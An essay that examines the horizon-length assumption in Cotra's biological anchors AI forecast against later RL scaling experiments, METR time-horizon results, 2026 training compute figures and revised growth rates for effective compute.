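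Cotra also added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second instead of the 32 seconds typical of her short band. She expected developers to add reinforcement learning, but with many orders of magnitude less data than pretraining. Shortening the horizon from 32 seconds to one lowers the compute requirement by 1.5 orders of magnitude, which brings the forecast forward by about four years at the pace she originally assumed. Other revisions also contributed to the ten-year shift in her median. For example, she concluded that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed.

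In the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo still named horizon length as one of two reasons his estimate of the required training compute was a few orders of magnitude below Cotra's. The other was that he trusted the comparison with the human brain less. Cotra answered that she now agreed with him on both. Short-horizon language models "plus tinkering" had come to seem like the default to her, and she counted Kokotajlo and Christiano among the people whose views in 2020 had been more accurate than hers.

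Despite this agreement, their forecasts still differed. Asked when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, Kokotajlo gave a median of four years and Cotra one of thirteen. She thought this would take a larger model and more engineering than he did, partly because language models were still poor at learning from examples in their prompts and unusual inputs could easily make them fail. By her account, Christiano gave more weight than she did to language models with a lot of tinkering, but also expected everything to be difficult and slow, so his timelines were perhaps a bit longer than hers. Habryka also reported a disagreement about spending. Developers could scale up quickly for a few years by buying more of the available hardware. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would probably arrive during that period, while Cotra thought it would more likely come afterwards.

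The third participant, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, gave a median of forty years, largely because he doubted that such models capture everything that matters. All three said they would expect transformative AI substantially sooner if AI models became much better at transfer, for instance if a model trained on one genre of video game could quickly learn another.

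## Checking the horizon assumption against experiments and later models

Cotra's formula makes training compute proportional to effective horizon length, but she had no experiment showing this when she wrote it. A reader of the draft asked where "linearly" came from. Horizon length reminded the reader of the optimal batch size, the number of examples a model should process before each adjustment, so they expected a stranger relationship with the amount of data, perhaps exponential or logarithmic.

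Cotra agreed that this uncertainty was a big deal. She thought it was already leading her to put more weight on short horizons and on training needing more computation than any anchor implies. But she predicted that researchers could demonstrate linear scaling in clean artificial cases. For instance, she expected the training computation to double if someone inserted a blank frame between every two frames of an Atari game.

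That example holds almost by construction, since the model has to process twice as many frames to get the same information. It provides little evidence about tasks whose horizon is long because rewards arrive late and the model must work out which of its many actions earned them.

### A test with handwritten digits

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested that harder case at OpenAI. Their agent sees a handwritten digit, names it, and immediately gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The digits are independent of each other, so the task's true horizon is one step. The researchers lengthened it artificially by having the learning algorithm also credit each answer with the rewards from roughly the next h steps, for values of h from 1 to 256. Those later rewards don't depend on the answer, so they only add noise.

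More noise means that the algorithm must average over more samples before it can tell which way to adjust the parameters. The theory predicts that

**Samples needed = A + B × h**

A is the number of samples the task would require if the algorithm credited every reward correctly, and B × h is the number of extra samples needed because it credits some rewards to the wrong actions. Both A and B depend on the model's size and the performance it has to reach. Hilton and his colleagues counted the samples that models of ten sizes needed to reach 99% accuracy, and the counts followed this formula closely, although the fit was worse for short horizons and large models.

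Doubling the horizon doubles the number of samples needed only when the fixed part of that number is negligible. Suppose the fixed part equals the part proportional to the horizon when the horizon is 100 steps. Increasing the horizon from 10 steps to 20 then adds 9% to the number of samples, while increasing it from 1,000 to 2,000 adds 91%. Hilton and colleagues thought it unclear whether the fixed part is ever negligible for realistic tasks.

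The horizon mainly changed the scaling law's coefficient, as Cotra had assumed, rather than its exponent. Coefficients also differed between tasks. For compute-efficient training, a model of a given size had to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than on the digit task with h = 1. This supports Cotra's assumption that some tasks need orders of magnitude more data than others, though the experiment doesn't show how much of that difference comes from the horizon.

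Hilton later explained that, because of the fixed part, long-horizon training needs less compute than it would if compute were simply proportional to horizon length. But the experiment leaves out sparse rewards, which are part of Cotra's definition, and including them could raise the compute requirement again. It also leaves out exploration, because an agent labelling digits never has to search for a strategy that earns any reward. The experiment covers only a 256-fold range of horizons, whereas Cotra's three bands cover a billionfold range.

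### The difficulty of measuring a real task

In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a researcher at Epoch AI reviewed the wider evidence and tentatively concluded that forecasters can't use the horizon term in practice. One way to estimate it is to fit scaling laws to the task itself, which takes many careful experiments. Published exponents for how data should grow with model size vary widely, and the researcher thought many of them were probably wrong even though excellent teams had measured them. If such teams can get the exponent wrong, the coefficient for a task that no model has yet learned presumably can't be estimated.

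The other way is to reason from the length of the task's feedback loops, as Cotra did. The reviewer thought this probably gives too high an estimate. Running a company has feedback loops of months or years, but someone learning to do it probably gets most of the useful feedback much sooner. Nobody knows how to break such a task into shorter parts, or how much each part matters. The reviewer suggested dividing training into phases, each with its own horizon, and estimating the compute for each phase separately, but had not tested this.

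Kokotajlo first took the argument to be about the exponent. He calculated in his head that exponents between 0.3 and 1.6 would spread the compute requirement over about fifteen orders of magnitude. The reviewer replied that the exponent was probably 1, and that the horizon would be hard to estimate even if everyone agreed on the exponent. Kokotajlo had somewhat more confidence in the scaling laws but accepted that the uncertainty should cover many orders of magnitude. He attributed much of his disagreement with Cotra about timelines to techniques like imitation and fine-tuning.

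The reviewer advised keeping a broad distribution over horizons and perhaps leaning towards the short end, because researchers had often turned long-horizon problems into short-horizon ones.

### Long horizons in reinforcement learning

Experiments since then suggest that how much harder a long horizon makes training depends heavily on the training method. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested four standard methods of offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. Each method was given up to a billion recorded steps on each of four simulated robot tasks, a thousand times the usual amount. All four methods failed completely at the hardest task, which involves moving eight cubes. Performance often levelled off far below the maximum, and using models up to 35 times larger did not fix this.

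The researchers blamed the length of the horizon. Many of these methods learn the value of a situation partly from their own estimate of the value of the next one, so errors accumulate over a long sequence. Predicting the next word doesn't have this problem. Performance improved substantially when the researchers shortened the horizon, either by looking many steps ahead at a time or by having the model choose intermediate goals. Their own method, which does both, was the only one to make real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master all of them.

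If more data stops helping, training requirements grow more than proportionally with the horizon, at least for that method. Changing the method can remove much of the added requirement, but has its own risks. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a learner restricted to short segments of experience may be unable to tell good strategies from bad ones, even with unlimited data. This casts doubt on the hope that developers can always break a long task into short ones.

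Results for language models are more encouraging. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained grade-school maths problems so that each answer fed into the next problem, and rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model only for the final answer. They began with single problems and worked up to chains of five. Accuracy rose from 6.7% to 18.8% on chains of four, and from 3.6% to 9.8% on chains of five. Accuracy on long chains did not improve when the model trained only on chains of five, or on a random mixture of lengths with the same compute.

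A model that solves 3.6% of the longest chains gets a reward about once in 28 attempts, and rewards rapidly become rarer as chains grow longer. Motwani and colleagues show theoretically that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with length if training uses only full-length chains, and much more slowly if it works up through shorter ones. Practice on single problems was not enough, however. The model initially solved 83% of them, so it would have solved 69% of two-problem chains if the errors were independent, but it solved only 35%. It also had to keep track of the chain, a skill it needed practice on chains to acquire. This fits Kokotajlo's view that a little training on long tasks is very effective after a lot of training on short ones, though a chain of five school problems is still a very short task.

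The philosopher Toby Ord was less optimistic about reinforcement learning in language models. In October 2025 he used OpenAI's published charts to estimate that raising a model's score on a maths competition from 20% to 80% requires either about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning or letting the model think 100 times longer. He also estimated that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as predicting text.

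This is roughly what one would expect from Cotra's definition. At the reading speed used for GPT-3, a model that writes 10,000 tokens before anyone checks its answer goes through about 34 subjective minutes for one piece of feedback. Developers could train models this way because they started with very little reinforcement learning. Ord thought the gains that needed relatively little compute would end once reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. xAI's Grok 4 seemed to have reached that point by July 2025.

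### What METR's time horizon measures

Progress on long tasks has nevertheless continued. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes its main measure as the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. METR extended its tests in November 2026, when it published its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

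This time horizon describes what a finished model can do, whereas Cotra's describes the feedback a model needs in training. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* confuses the two when it treats the short horizon anchor as ruled out because models can already do tasks much longer than a few seconds. The short anchor implies that training on short horizons could be enough for transformative AI, and it doesn't limit how long the resulting model can work. A model's success on week-long tasks would be evidence for the short anchor if the model had been trained mostly on short horizons.

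Most training was probably on short-horizon tasks, at least by number of samples. The AI Futures Project guessed that training might consist of 90% text prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. But that 1% could account for most of the computation if its samples are long enough. The growth of reinforcement learning since then makes the average horizon harder to guess.

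The results show that a model can complete week-long software tasks without having practised billions of tasks of that length, but they are weaker evidence about work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Cotra's definition gives these kinds of task a long horizon because feedback is noisy or late. But a model might fail at them for other reasons, and the tests do not measure whether it could learn a new profession over several months, the ability that originally led Cotra to expect long horizons.

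The exact horizon lengths are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

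### A rough check with 2026 training compute

The compute used for recent models gives another way to test the horizon assumption. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, had used less than 1e26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Cotra's requirements assume the methods of 2020, so a fair comparison has to add the efficiency gained since then. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. Over six years this gives

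**1e26 × 6^6 ≈ 5e30 FLOP**

At the threefold rate in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the result is 1e26 × 3^6, or about 7e28 FLOP. Both figures are upper limits. The higher one is about half of Cotra's published median for the short horizon anchor and less than a thousandth of her median for the medium horizon anchor.

Turning compute into a horizon also requires the model's size. By Cotra's formula, the same budget pays for a horizon about 63 times longer if the model has a tenth of the parameters:

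| Parameters | Horizon at sixfold gains | Horizon at threefold gains |
|---|---|---|
| 3e14 (Cotra's central value) | 0.7 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 3e13 | 45 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 3e12 | 48 minutes | 45 seconds |

Even the longest of these is far shorter than a 40-hour working week. With a horizon that long, the smallest model in the table would need about 2e32 FLOP, roughly fifty times the higher estimate. If OpenAI's models used similar amounts of compute, the length of the tasks they can do is a very poor guide to the horizon in Cotra's formula.

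The efficiency rate is the least certain part of the calculation. Assuming sixfold rather than threefold gains changes the answer by a factor of 64, and nobody has trained a model with 2020 methods and 5e30 FLOP to see whether it would match a current one.

Whether these models are transformative is also debatable. The world economy has not begun to grow ten times faster. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that something close to her revised standard, automating AI research, may be happening at Anthropic. She was discussing an investigation by METR, where she now works. The investigation, much of whose evidence is redacted, found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably most of the reason the faster pace had lasted.

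Cotra estimated that doubling the overall pace of research would require AI to make researchers about ten times faster, because they also depend on computation for experiments. In 2022 she had imagined the whole field moving ten times faster, so a doubling at one company falls well short of that. If these models or their immediate successors prove transformative, her medium and long anchors were too high, either because the horizon was too long or because a brain-sized model was unnecessary. If they don't, the comparison gives only a lower limit on the requirement, and all three bands are compatible with that limit.

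### Errors in the other inputs

Cotra's forecast now looks too late to many people, but the horizon assumption may not be the reason. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports John Crox's finding that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, against the 3.6-fold growth expected by Cotra and by Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023. Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition and assumed slower progress than it found, because she expected a transformative task to be harder to optimise for. Later research found that progress is faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. When Crox put the measured growth into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

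Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had noticed a related weakness in Cotra's model, which used single values for algorithmic progress and the falling price of computation when it should have used distributions. The horizon could vary by nine orders of magnitude, and this difference may be part of why it looked like the biggest uncertainty.

A simple projection shows how much the growth rate matters. It starts from the roughly 1e23 FLOP used for GPT-3 in 2020 and ignores any ceiling on growth:

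| Anchor | Published median | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1e31 FLOP | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 FLOP | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 1e38 FLOP | 2047 | 2035 |

At the measured growth rate, the long horizon anchor gives about the same arrival date for transformative AI as the short horizon anchor would have given at the expected rate. The gap between the short and medium horizon dates shrinks to about three years, so even the actual arrival date would be weak evidence about which horizon band was right.
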